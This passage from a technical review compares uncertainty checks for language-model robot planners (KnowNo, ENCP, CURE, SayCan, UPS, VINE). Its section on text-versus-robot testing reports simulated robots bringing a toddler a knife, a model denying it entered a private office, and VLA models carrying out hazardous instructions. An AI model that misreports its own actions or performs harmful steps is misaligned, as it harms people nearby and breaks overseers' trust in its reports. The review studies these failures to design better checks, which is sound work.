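The comparison of ReCAPA's parts is more useful for designing checks. On the second simulator, the full system succeeded in 75% of episodes. That fell to 67% without the level that represents the whole task and to 62% without the subgoal level, so comparing actions with an intermediate goal appears to help at least as much as comparing them with the final one. At run time, this comparison works much like an uncertainty check. The software scores several candidate actions against the current subgoal and accepts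 one only if its score passes a threshold. If none passes, it lowers the threshold and tries again. If that also fails, it takes the action the network originally rated highest, rather than stopping or asking the user.

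## Checking the plan before the robot moves

A wrong plan is easiest to correct before the arm moves, when the robot only has to ask the user a question. Most checks at this point build on KnowNo, the 2023 system behind the bowl request. Ren and colleagues designed it to ask for help only as often as needed to reach a success rate chosen in advance.

### Turning the next step into a multiple-choice question

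A language model writes a step token by token, so the obvious confidence score is the product of the token probabilities. That product shrinks as the step gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token step scores 0.59 and a twelve-token step scores 0.28. The score also depends on phrasing. "Open the microwave and put the bowl in" and "put the bowl in the microwave after opening it" describe the same action, but the action's probability is split between them, so each sentence has a lower probability than the action itself.

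KnowNo gets around both problems by reducing the choice to a single letter:

1. The software describes the scene in text, adds the user's instruction and a few worked examples, and prompts the planner for four possible next steps that differ in meaning.
2. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
3. A second prompt shows the five lettered options and asks for the letter of the correct one. The planner's probabilities for A to E become the scores.
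4. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold, which it has set by conformal prediction on 400 labelled examples.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose among the remaining options, often through an ordinary question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?"

If the fifth option is in the set, the person can also reply that the right step is missing from the list and name it. If the set contains nothing correct, the person stops the robot.

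Ren and colleagues tested how much the multiple-choice letters help by applying the same conformal method to the probabilities of whole phrases instead. With an error limit of 15%, the robot asked for help in 32% of simulated scenarios with unusual object names, compared with 18% for KnowNo. When the instructions were vague about numbers, it asked every time, compared with 79% for KnowNo. Correcting the phrase scores for length made almost no difference, so the multiple-choice format seems to improve the model's confidence estimates in some way besides removing the effect of length.

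The conformal guarantee holds even when the model scores the options poorly, but the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still reached the target of 85% correct plans in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the Google model used in most of the experiments.

### Plans with several steps

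Basic conformal prediction assumes that examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Steps in a plan violate this assumption because what the robot does at step one changes what it faces at step two. Errors also accumulate across steps, so four steps with 85% coverage each would give the whole plan only 52% coverage if the steps were independent. An engineer could divide the 15% error limit among the steps, but each of the four would then have a limit of 3.75%, and the robot would ask about nearly everything.

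KnowNo calibrates on whole plans and gives each plan one score, the planner's probability for the correct step at which it was least confident:

$$\hat f(\bar x)_{\bar y} = \min_{t}\, \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}.$$

Here $x^t$ is the text the planner receives at step $t$, $y^t$ is the correct step, and the bars denote whole sequences. If the planner gave the four correct steps of a microwave job probabilities of 0.95, 0.40, 0.88 and 0.91, the job's score is 0.40, the lowest of the four. The usual procedure then computes a threshold from the scores of 400 jobs.

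At run time the robot sees only the current step, so it cannot compute the minimum over the whole plan. It can instead apply the 0.12 threshold to each step as it comes. The minimum is at least 0.12 exactly when the value for every step is at least 0.12, so the correct sequence passes these separate checks exactly when it would have passed a test of the complete plan.

The calibration plans all follow correct actions, but a real robot might make a mistake and reach scenes that no calibration plan contains. The proof covers this case. As long as each set contains the correct step, the robot performs it, either because it is the only option left or because the person picks it. The scenes therefore stay like those in the calibration plans until a set first omits the correct step. The attempt then already counts as a failure, so nothing that happens afterwards can raise the failure rate.

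This guarantee makes the robot ask about some choices that it would have settled alone under a step-by-step threshold. A single confusing step lowers the score of an entire plan, and enough such plans lower the threshold for every step, including the easy ones.

Some requests also have several right answers. If the user asks for a soda and either the Coke or the Sprite will do, KnowNo calibrates on whichever acceptable option the planner rates highest. In a plan with several steps, the guarantee covers only the sequence that follows from the highest-ranked acceptable option, so the user has to choose that option too. Ren and colleagues therefore show the options in ranked order. If Coke is ranked first and the user picks Sprite, the guarantee strictly no longer applies.

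### How much help the robot needed

The simulated tests used a table with three blocks and three bowls, with 200 trials per method in each of three settings. The instructions used unusual names ("receptacle" for a bowl), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to the green bowl", when the user meant one particular side). KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target overall.

KnowNo's main competitor, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities but adds options from most to least likely until their probabilities total the target success rate. This would work if the planner were calibrated, but in some settings it missed the target, and the gap grew as the instructions became vaguer. In the vaguest settings, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Asking the model to state whether it was certain worked well at some success levels, but the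 user couldn't choose the level. Counting answers over 20 different prompts also did well, but it took 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the prompts produced the right answer.

Two further tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a user's tastes, which the prompt only partly described. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set so that both methods chose the right plan equally often and differed mainly in how much help they needed.

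| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced human help by 10 to 24% across all the experiments. This is a useful reduction, but KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot at home might ask much less often. The results support the claim that KnowNo asks more efficiently than the alternatives, but they provide little evidence about whether people would tolerate being asked this often.

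### What the guarantee assumes

The 85% in KnowNo's guarantee is a task success rate only under certain assumptions. One, standard in conformal prediction, is that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. A new kitchen may violate this assumption, but recalibrating is feasible because labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for plans with several steps. The user would have to reveal their true intentions during labelling.

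The guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, which the experiments assumed throughout. A tired user who says "yes, that one" without looking breaks the guarantee.

The text description has to match the scene as well. In the sorting test, the object detector tended to confuse peanut butter with a meat patty because both were dark, so Ren and colleagues changed the scenarios to keep such items from appearing together. That was reasonable in a study of planning, but similar-looking items can appear together on a real kitchen shelf.

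The action model must carry out any step the planner chooses. In the kitchen test, the robot used a learned model for most picking and placing. For hard tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, it used scripted movements and object locations supplied in advance.

Suppose instead that the right plan survives in 85% of cases and the arm succeeds in 85% of the cases in which it gets the right plan. The robot then completes

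$$0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.7225,$$

or about 72% of its tasks. This assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. If the 15% of scenes that defeat the planner never overlap with the 15% that defeat the arm, the figure falls to 70%, and if they are the same scenes it rises to 85%. The office kitchen came close to the independent case: 87% of plans were right and 76% of tasks succeeded, which implies that execution worked about 87% of the time. In the sorting test, simple pick-and-place movements lost only two percentage points.

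The loss is much larger for longer plans. In KnowNo's sequence-level guarantee, planning error counts once for the whole job, but the arm has to succeed at every step. If the planner succeeds 85% of the time and the arm succeeds 85% of the time at each step, a four-step job succeeds 0.85 × 0.85⁴ of the time, or 44%. Stricter planning cannot make up for the arm's failures, because even a perfect planner would reach only 52%. Uncertainty-aware policy steering, a later method, drops the assumption that the arm can execute any chosen step.

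The 15% error rate also counts two kinds of failure equally, though their consequences are very different. If the set omits the correct step but contains two wrong ones, the person sees them and stops the robot. If the set contains only one step and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. An engineer who cares about damage would have to measure the second kind separately.

### Long routes with changing options

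A robot that follows directions through a building faces the same planning problem with more decisions. At each point it chooses the next viewpoint or stops, and the number of choices varies from place to place. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) extends KnowNo's idea to this setting with a method called episode-normalised conformal prediction. The method still gives each attempt a single score, taken from its worst step, and it works for routes of any length.

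They first show what goes wrong when an engineer pools the steps of all calibration routes and treats them as independent examples. One common score for an action is the total probability of all the actions ranked above it, so the planner's first choice always scores zero. If the first choice was right in at least 70% of the pooled steps, a 70% target sets the threshold to zero, so only the first choice remains in the set and the robot never asks for help.

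ENCP also adjusts each score for how sure the planner is at that moment. If $s(x_t,a)$ is the basic score of action $a$ and $p_{\max}(x_t)$ is the planner's highest probability at step $t$, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{norm}}(x_t,a) = \frac{s(x_t,a)}{2-p_{\max}(x_t)}.$$

The denominator lies between 1 and 2 and grows as the planner's uncertainty increases. For example, with the simpler basic score of one minus the action's probability and an illustrative threshold of 0.6, an action needs a probability of at least 0.37 to stay in the set when the top choice has a probability of 0.95. If the top choice has a probability of only 0.40, the minimum falls to 0.04, so the set widens when no action is clearly the most probable. A version that replaced this formula with a small trained network produced larger sets and did not consistently improve coverage.

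Feliren and colleagues calibrated on buildings from the planners' training data and tested in new buildings. The table shows results for DUET, one of four navigation models, using the score based on higher-ranked actions.

| Target | Pooled steps: correct action in set | Pooled steps: average set | ENCP: correct action in set | ENCP: average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% | 2.7 actions | 96.5% | 6.7 actions |
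| 80% | 72.3% | 1.6 actions | 93.4% | 6.0 actions |
| 70% | 62.1% | 1.0 actions | 89.9% | 5.2 actions |

These percentages are averages over steps, but the guarantee covers whole routes, which is a stricter requirement. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, whole-route coverage averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the target over 300 random splits. In the new buildings, only one of six combinations of model and dataset reached the target. The larger sets are therefore partly a safety margin that helps with the average step but is usually still too small for a whole route.

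To test how useful the sets are in practice, Feliren and colleagues triggered a request for help whenever DUET's set exceeded a given size. A simulator with access to the goal and the map then supplied the correct action.

| DUET asks when its set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| more than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
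| more than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The first questions help the most. Each additional percentage point of asking raises success by about 0.9 points at the start but only about 0.2 by the last row. That row corresponds to KnowNo's rule of asking whenever more than one option remains, and an engineer with a busy user would probably choose a rule that asks less often. The best size limit has to be chosen on separate data, because this comparison tried the limits on the test routes. Real helpers would also make mistakes, especially if they had to orient themselves in a building they saw only through the robot's camera.

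### Why the planner is unsure

A conformal set shows that several options remain plausible, but not whether the request was ambiguous or the task unfamiliar to the planner.

Introspective planning, which Liang, Zhang and Fisac published in 2024, is meant to make the planner's uncertainty match the ambiguity of the request. Before scoring the options, the software searches a knowledge base and adds the relevant entries to the prompt. It then keeps a high-confidence set of plans, much as KnowNo does. For the bowl, a useful entry would explain that metal should not go in a microwave. The planner should then give the metal bowl a lower probability, and the robot could pick the plastic one without asking. The method's weakness is that the knowledge base has no entries for unfamiliar hazards.

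*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reasons for uncertainty separately. Its system, CURE, runs after the planner has written a plan. A frozen Llama model processes the instruction, the scene description and the plan. Its internal activations at the last token serve as a summary of the task, from which small networks compute three numbers.

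The first is ambiguity, $A_{\text{amb}}$, a score between 0 and 1. A trained network estimates it quickly, and a slower method prompts a language model to judge whether the request identifies one object and one location. The second is the plan's expected success rate, $p$. The same network learns to estimate it from records of whether planned steps worked, using only requests with a clear goal, because success is undefined when the goal is unclear.

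The third number, $A_{\text{sim}}$, measures how unfamiliar a task is, although its name suggests similarity. It comes from random network distillation, a technique researchers first used to make learning agents explore. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained to reproduce its outputs on known tasks. The score is the distance between the two networks' outputs, which is small on familiar tasks and larger on unfamiliar ones because the second network wasn't trained on them. Nobody has to label any task as unfamiliar.

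CURE combines the numbers into an overall uncertainty:

$$U = 1-\alpha_1(1-\alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p+\alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}},$$

where the three constants set the weights. With all the weights at 1 and invented inputs, the formula gives:

| Situation | $A_{\text{amb}}$ | $p$ | $A_{\text{sim}}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request, familiar task | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Two bowls fit the request | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
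| Unfamiliar kind of bowl | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The two bowls and the unfamiliar bowl get almost the same total, but the robot needs to ask the user a question only when there are two bowls. An engineer would do better to keep the three numbers separate and give each its own threshold, because adding them together loses the distinction that CURE was built to make.

Yin and colleagues count both ambiguity and unfamiliarity as epistemic uncertainty. They call a low expected success rate intrinsic uncertainty, meaning that something in the environment may cause even a sensible plan to fail. But their $p$ will also be low when the arm cannot do the job, so it mixes chance with incapability. Still, it begins to relax KnowNo's assumption that every chosen step succeeds.

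In kitchen and tabletop tests against eight baselines, CURE's confidence agreed best with what happened when the robot carried out the plans. One measure of this was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the plans by confidence with their order by success rate:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of plan $i$, and $n$ is the number of plans. If a check orders five plans correctly except for swapping two neighbours, $\rho$ is 0.9. Yin and colleagues also tracked how the success rate rose as the robot asked for help more often, which is closer to what a user would notice. Their comparison is a little hard on KnowNo, though. It used only the probability of KnowNo's best option as a confidence score, while KnowNo itself decides by counting the options above a calibrated threshold. CURE has no such threshold built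 in, and its score can exceed 1, so an engineer would have to add one, for example by conformal prediction.

### What a check on text leaves out

KnowNo's planner receives the kitchen as a list of object names. If the detector misses the metal bowl, the list contains only one bowl and the request no longer appears ambiguous. The planner gives one option a high probability, the conformal set shrinks to that option, and the robot starts moving. Calibration on correct lists cannot reveal this problem and may even hide it, because a planner that does well on correct lists gets a threshold that lets the robot act on confident answers.

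A planner that looks at the images itself needs no list, but it can still misread the scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by testing the five latest generally available models in Anthropic's Claude family on six everyday scenarios, each presented in two forms. In one form, the model read about the situation as a text hypothetical. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot in that situation.

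The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but as robots they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and caution that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in the real world. The comparison between text and robot is more informative than the rates, since good answers in text were weak evidence of good behaviour in the same situation.

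The office result also matters because a robot that misreports where it has been is likewise unreliable in reporting on its own work. If software asks the planner whether a step went well and accepts the answer without checking it, the answer may provide no useful information.

Other recent tests find the same gap but point to different causes. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes 91 hazardous tabletop scenes, such as a microwave with a cat in the path of its door, and 12 safe ones. When asked directly, ten of twelve vision-language models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Harm was most common when only the image showed the danger, and in about half of the harmful episodes the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Poor perception could explain those episodes, but in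 the rest the model mentioned at least one of the two and harm still occurred.

*SayDo* (2026) emphasizes this second kind of failure. It also reports large differences between text and robot versions of a task for models with downloadable weights, but finds that the models mostly do notice the hazard. It suggests this happens because safety training covers conversations much better than control loops. The results of *SafetyALFRED* (2026) fit this explanation fairly well. Models that answered more safety questions correctly were hardly better at dealing with the hazard when they had to act. The gap between answering and acting was widest when the models received data about the scene along with the images. That extra data should have narrowed the gap if poor visual perception were the whole problem.

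The two causes call for different checks. If the model detects the danger but continues with the plan, separate software can ask it directly before each step whether the step is risky, and block the step if it answers yes. The direct answers in *Look Before You Jump In* suggest that this would catch many dangerous steps. It would also block some harmless ones, since the models in *SafetyALFRED* tended to report hazards that were not there. If the model fails to detect the cat, asking it again is unlikely to help, and the check needs another source of information, such as a separate detector monitoring the door's path.

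In a layered robot, the check on the plan has to sit above the action model. The eight VLA models in *Look Before You Jump In* almost never refused an instruction. They did little harm only because they could rarely complete the tasks, and fine-tuning that made them more capable also made them more harmful.

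## Checking whether the robot can carry out the step

KnowNo assumes the arm can carry out the chosen step, but a sensible step can still be impossible. For example, a bowl may be wider than the open gripper or buried under other dishes. Sometimes the arm could physically make the movement, but the action model's training demonstrations didn't include it, so the model does something else.

A planner has little information about whether the robot can carry out a step. It learned about bowls and microwaves from text and pictures, which don't record what a particular action model can do with a particular arm. What the action model can do also changes whenever engineers retrain it. *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that told a robot to move a green sponge too wide for its gripper. A stronger general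 model may not help much. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), Gemini models with higher scores on standard vision-language benchmarks were not reliably better at directing an action model. Letting the planner reason before it answered mattered much more than its size.

Checking whether the robot can carry out a step requires the probability that this robot will succeed at the step in this scene. The planner does not provide that probability.

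### Multiplying two scores

SayCan was an early attempt to supply that number. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a kitchen robot a library of skills, each with a short description and an estimate of its chance of success. The software scores each skill by

$$\text{score} = p(\text{right step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{success} \mid \text{scene, skill}).$$

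The language model provides the first factor. The second comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict future reward. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward equals the probability of success. The two factors are multiplied because a skill makes progress only if it is the right one and it succeeds.

Suppose the user wants the bowl in the microwave, but there are plates stacked in it (the numbers are invented).

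| Skill | Right step | Success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bowl | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Lift out the plates | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would have chosen the bowl. The product reverses the order, so the robot clears the plates first.

Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and human raters judged whether each plan was right. With the value functions, 84% of the plans were right, compared with 67% without them. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that started at different stages of a task, for example with the can already in the robot's hand. The robot planned seven of these correctly with the value functions and two without. The value functions therefore helped most when the plan had to account for the current state of the scene. The experiment provides less evidence about whether they predicted failed grasps.

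There are reasons to doubt that the value functions measured the robot's real chance of success. The raw values could not be used as probabilities, so Ahn and colleagues rescaled them by hand. For picking, they mapped 0.2 to zero and 0.5 to one, which turns a raw value of 0.35 into a 50% chance of success. They assumed that putting an object down always works. The value function for picking came from one controller, but a different controller, trained by imitation, moved the arm because it succeeded more often. In a separate test with drawers, all 21 plans were right, but the robot completed only a third of the tasks. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

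The product also has weaknesses as an uncertainty check. The robot picks the skill with the highest product, even if every skill is likely to fail. The only fallback is the option "done", which has a fixed success value of 0.1 so that planning ends when nothing else is feasible. The robot therefore gives the same signal when it gives up as when it finishes. Like CURE's total, the product also hides the reason for doubt. A score of 0.27 could come from a step that is probably wrong but easy (0.3 × 0.9) or from one that is probably right but hard (0.9 × 0.3).

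SayCan also needs a success estimate for every skill in its library, which is hard to provide for a VLA model because it accepts any phrase. One solution is to train the planner's own model to predict success. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) includes this among the skills it trains, along with describing the changes an action should cause. Another is to have the action model propose movements and then check where they would lead.

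### Choosing among predicted outcomes

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, take this second route. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), runs two or three times per task, before phases such as grasping and placing:

1. The action model, a diffusion policy, generates ten candidate movements from the current camera images.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future images from the current ones and an action, predicts the result of each candidate. One chunk is too short to show where a movement leads, so the action model generates the next chunk from the predicted images, and the two networks alternate until the end of the phase.
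3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The software merges candidates with equivalent descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model gives each option a probability of matching the instruction.
5. The software keeps every option that passes a conformal threshold.

The options in KnowNo are steps that a language model rates as sensible, while those in UPS are outcomes that the action model is predicted to produce in the current scene. A movement that the action model cannot produce should therefore not appear among the UPS options.

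But ten samples can miss a movement that the action model produces only occasionally. If 20% of the model's samples move toward the left bin, all ten will miss that movement about 11% of the time. If only 5% do, all ten will miss it about 60% of the time. "None of the above" therefore means that the movement is rare or impossible, and drawing more samples could sometimes avoid a call for help.

#### The threshold

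Each calibration example is a whole task with an instruction, the options at each check and the correct answers. Its score is

$$\kappa = 1-\min_i\;\min_{y\in Y_i} P(y\mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the input to check $i$ and $Y_i$ is the set of all correct options there. The outer minimum picks out the worst check in the task, as in KnowNo. The inner minimum is new. KnowNo needs only one acceptable option in the set, while UPS aims to include all of them, so that the robot does not choose between two bins on the user's behalf. As a result, it may also ask users who don't mind which bin it uses.

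Yuan and colleagues used 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction for calibration and 40 for testing, half of them ambiguous, with a target coverage of 85%. Since 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, the threshold is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores. With 80 calibration examples, the true coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for KnowNo's 400 examples. Testing on 40 cases adds a sampling error of about 5.6 points, so a measured coverage of 85% only roughly confirms that the target was met.

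#### Scoring through possible intents

Vision-language models are often overconfident when every option looks alike. Suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten options put it in the right-hand hole. A model that scores the options directly gives almost all the probability to that hole, although the user might be left-handed.

UPS avoids this by splitting the judgement into parts. The model first lists possible intents $\theta$, then estimates how likely each one is given the instruction $\mathcal L$, and finally scores the options as if each intent were certain. The software combines the results:

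$$P(y\mid \text{options},\mathcal L)=\sum_\theta P(y\mid \text{options},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\mathcal L).$$

With invented numbers, the example works out as follows:

| Option | If right-handed (0.6) | If left-handed (0.4) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the right hole | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

Yuan and colleagues report calibration scores that put the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.6, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.4, so both options stay.

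The result depends on the model's estimate of how likely each intent is. About 90% of people are right-handed. If the model used that figure, the combined probabilities would be 0.86 and 0.14, and the robot would use the hole on the right without asking. Most users would be happy with this, but left-handed users would get the wrong hole every time.

In the tests, intent-based scores combined with conformal prediction gave the best balance between coverage and unnecessary questions. Step-by-step reasoning before scoring worked worse because the model classed almost everything as ambiguous, so the robot asked a question nearly every time. Yuan and colleagues had the model write its probabilities as numbers because the token probabilities of the answer letters were biased towards certain options.

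### Acting, asking or requesting a correction

The set of remaining options determines the response:

| Options left in the set | Response |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carry it out until the next check |
| Two or more options | Ask the user, rewrite the instruction with the answer and score again |
| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to correct the movement by remote control |

In the block example, the robot asks which hole the user means. If the user chooses the right hole, only that movement remains and the robot carries it out. If the user chooses the left hole, only "none of the above" remains and the robot asks for a physical correction. The robot therefore detects that it can't carry out a step only after the user has resolved the ambiguity. The rules don't cover an empty set of options, which can occur when three options each have a probability of about a third. The experiments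 always had two possible goals, but a kitchen with three similar bowls would need new calibration examples and a rule for empty sets.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a real arm that put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes, and on a simulated arm that placed a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. They compared it with Forewarn, an earlier method that also chooses among predicted outcomes but has no calibrated threshold. These are the results for 20 ambiguous instructions in the cup task:

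| Method | Task completed | Justified request for help | Wrong movement | Unnecessary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| UPS | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| UPS after learning from corrections | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Calibration and questions cut wrong movements from eight to two. Learning from corrections then raised completed tasks from 13 to 16, but wrong movements also rose, from two to four, and the robot made no more justified requests for help. A difference of two trials could easily be chance, but it is a reason to track wrong movements separately, because a success rate alone would show only the improvement.

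There is less evidence on incapability than on ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues report only 5 of 20 clear test instructions on the real robot, and 5 of 20 in simulation, for which none of the ten candidates was a correct placing movement. One real scene also had no good grasp.

### Where to trigger human help

The physical corrections also serve as training data. A small network learns the difference between the person's movement and the action model's, and a classifier determines when to apply this correction. In later runs, only half of the ten candidates include it, so that the robot keeps its old abilities.

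Because corrections take a person's time, Yuan and colleagues compared three ways to trigger them. UPS triggers a correction when no candidate achieves the goal. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. EnsembleDAgger triggers one when several copies of the action model predict different movements. The table shows the average share of time steps in each attempt that needed human intervention.

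| Task | UPS | Person watches | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block in hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

UPS needed about a fifth to a third as much intervention as the disagreement method. It scores only the predicted outcome, so it ignores differences between grips that would all work. The result favours triggers based on outcomes rather than movements, at least when a world model can predict the outcomes well.

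The comparison with HG-DAgger, in which a person keeps watch, is harder to interpret. The rates are almost the same on the block task, but the HG-DAgger rate leaves out the time the person spends watching, which is probably the method's largest burden on that person.

The metric also favours UPS by counting a clarifying question as a single intervention step. Suppose an attempt has 300 steps at ten per second, and the user takes five seconds to read and answer a question. The metric counts this as 1/300, or 0.003, although the user was busy for the equivalent of 50 steps, or 0.17. If half the attempts included one such question, counting the actual time would raise the average by about 0.08. On the cup task, UPS would then be at about 0.14, not far below the disagreement method. Answering a question is still easier than steering an arm, so the right weight for this question lies somewhere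 between 1 and 50 steps. An engineer could instead report questions and corrections separately.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the robots after training on the same number of corrections from each method. On the cup task, UPS completed 85% of all instructions, the person-triggered method 52.5% and the disagreement method 45%. Most of this gap comes from UPS's ability to choose among ten candidates, while the others carry out what the action model outputs. With that ability, UPS had already completed 75% before any retraining on corrections. To find out which trigger collects the most useful data, researchers would have to give all three trained models the same selection step.

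### What the guarantee depends on

The 85% guarantee that the set contains all the correct options depends on the descriptions matching what the movements would really do. If the world model shows a block in the hole when it would really get stuck on the rim, the description is false, and a vision-language model that judges it correctly will still approve the movement. Calibration does not correct for this, because people label the correct options using the same descriptions. If the descriptions are wrong in 10% of tasks, the guaranteed rate could fall to 75%.

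World models may also be least accurate in episodes that are going to fail, which is when the check matters most. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a model that predicts video along with its actions, so its predictions are easy to compare with the real result. In one failure in a familiar-looking scene, the predicted video correctly showed two blocks stacked in the wrong order, and a check like UPS could have caught the mistake. In another failure, the lighting, background, table height and objects had been randomly changed, and the predicted video no longer matched what happened. In these altered scenes, episodes with accurate early predictions succeeded about twice as often as those with poor ones.

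The errors can also be biased towards predicting success. *WorldGuide* (2026) describes how models that learn from successful demonstrations represent failed states as close to successful ones, so a mistake hardly changes the score. UPS reduces this risk by training its world model partly on the robot's own attempts, which made up 250 of the 350 recordings for the real tasks. Even so, Yuan and colleagues report slightly lower coverage on the block and nut tasks, where the world model had difficulty predicting contact precisely.

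On the real robot, the test instructions also came from the same list of wordings as the calibration instructions, so these tests provide little evidence of how UPS handles new phrasing. The simulated test used separate wordings.

Engineers have to recalibrate after every update to the action model, because each update changes its candidate actions. For a robot that learns continually, labelling 80 new tasks per update is a lot of work.

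The closed-loop results are a rough test of the whole chain. If completed tasks and justified requests for help both count as correct, UPS was correct in 36 of 40 cup trials before learning from corrections and in 34 afterwards. In simulation, the numbers were 32 and 33. The 85% target corresponds to 34 trials, so the results match the target about as closely as a test of this size can show.

### Planning with learned success probabilities

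UPS judges one phase at a time, but a robot may have to choose between whole plans with different chances of success. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, built a system called VINE for this purpose. Its planner describes the scene in text as a graph of objects and their relations. It proposes several next steps, predicts the graph that would follow each one, and continues from there to build a tree of possible plans. For each predicted scene $n$, a network estimates

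$$V(n)=\Pr(\text{the robot reaches the goal before a failure}\mid n),$$

where a failure is a state from which no further step can recover. The robot follows the path to the predicted scene with the best score. In one real test, it had to put a sponge into a cabinet that contained a clock, and the best-scoring plan pushed the clock aside first.

VINE learns these probabilities from both successful and failed attempts. The training target is 1 at the end of a success and 0 at the end of a failure, and the target for each earlier scene is based on the network's estimate for the next scene. Robot developers usually discard failed demonstrations, but without them no attempt would end with a target of 0, and training would not teach the network to give any plan a low score. Of the 450 recorded attempts at inserting plugs into a power strip, 218 were failures.

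The simulated tests included setups not in the training data, such as a new plug shape or a different object blocking the drawer.

| System | Plug insertion, new setups | Drawer packing, new setups |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 26.7% | 57.5% |
| π0 trained on failures too | 11.1% | 42.5% |
| VINE, plans scored by the planner's confidence | 28.9% | 52.5% |
| VINE, plans scored by success probability | 42.2% | 67.5% |

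The last two rows both use tree search, so the gain comes from the scores and the failure data behind them. The planner's confidence was a poor substitute for an estimate of success. When Park and colleagues trained the action model π0 directly on the same kind of data, it performed worse. They tried only one training method, but the results suggest that failed attempts are more useful for judging plans than for learning movements. VINE's action model learns only from successes.

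On a real arm, VINE also did better than π0 in all four comparisons. The largest difference was in packing a towel of a new colour, where VINE succeeded 55% of the time and π0 succeeded 30% of the time.

To serve as an uncertainty check, VINE still needs a threshold, because it carries out the best plan it finds even if the score is low. An engineer who adds one should not treat the scores as true probabilities. Park and colleagues describe their training loss as a guard against overestimation, but their formula penalises low estimates with a weight of 0.7 and high ones with only 0.3. For a final step that succeeds half the time, the loss is smallest at an estimate of 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 would allow a step that fails half the time. Choosing the best of several plans is less sensitive to such errors, and conformal prediction could set a better threshold.

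The text graph is also limited, because it can represent that a clock is in the cabinet but not that the remaining gap is a centimetre too narrow for the sponge.

Planning took 24 to 33 seconds, depending on how many steps the planner considered at each point. On the new plug setups, considering four steps instead of one raised success from 28.9% to 44.4%, but considering five lowered it to 40.0%. VINE searches only once, before the robot moves, so its estimates become outdated if a step leaves the scene in an unexpected state. Park and colleagues partly fixed this with an add-on that monitors how much the proposed movements vary. If they vary too much, the software lowers the current plan's score and switches to the next best plan. This raised success at drawer packing in new setups from 67.5% to 74.0%, but Park and colleagues had to set the trigger by hand for each task.

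### Learning the limits from attempts

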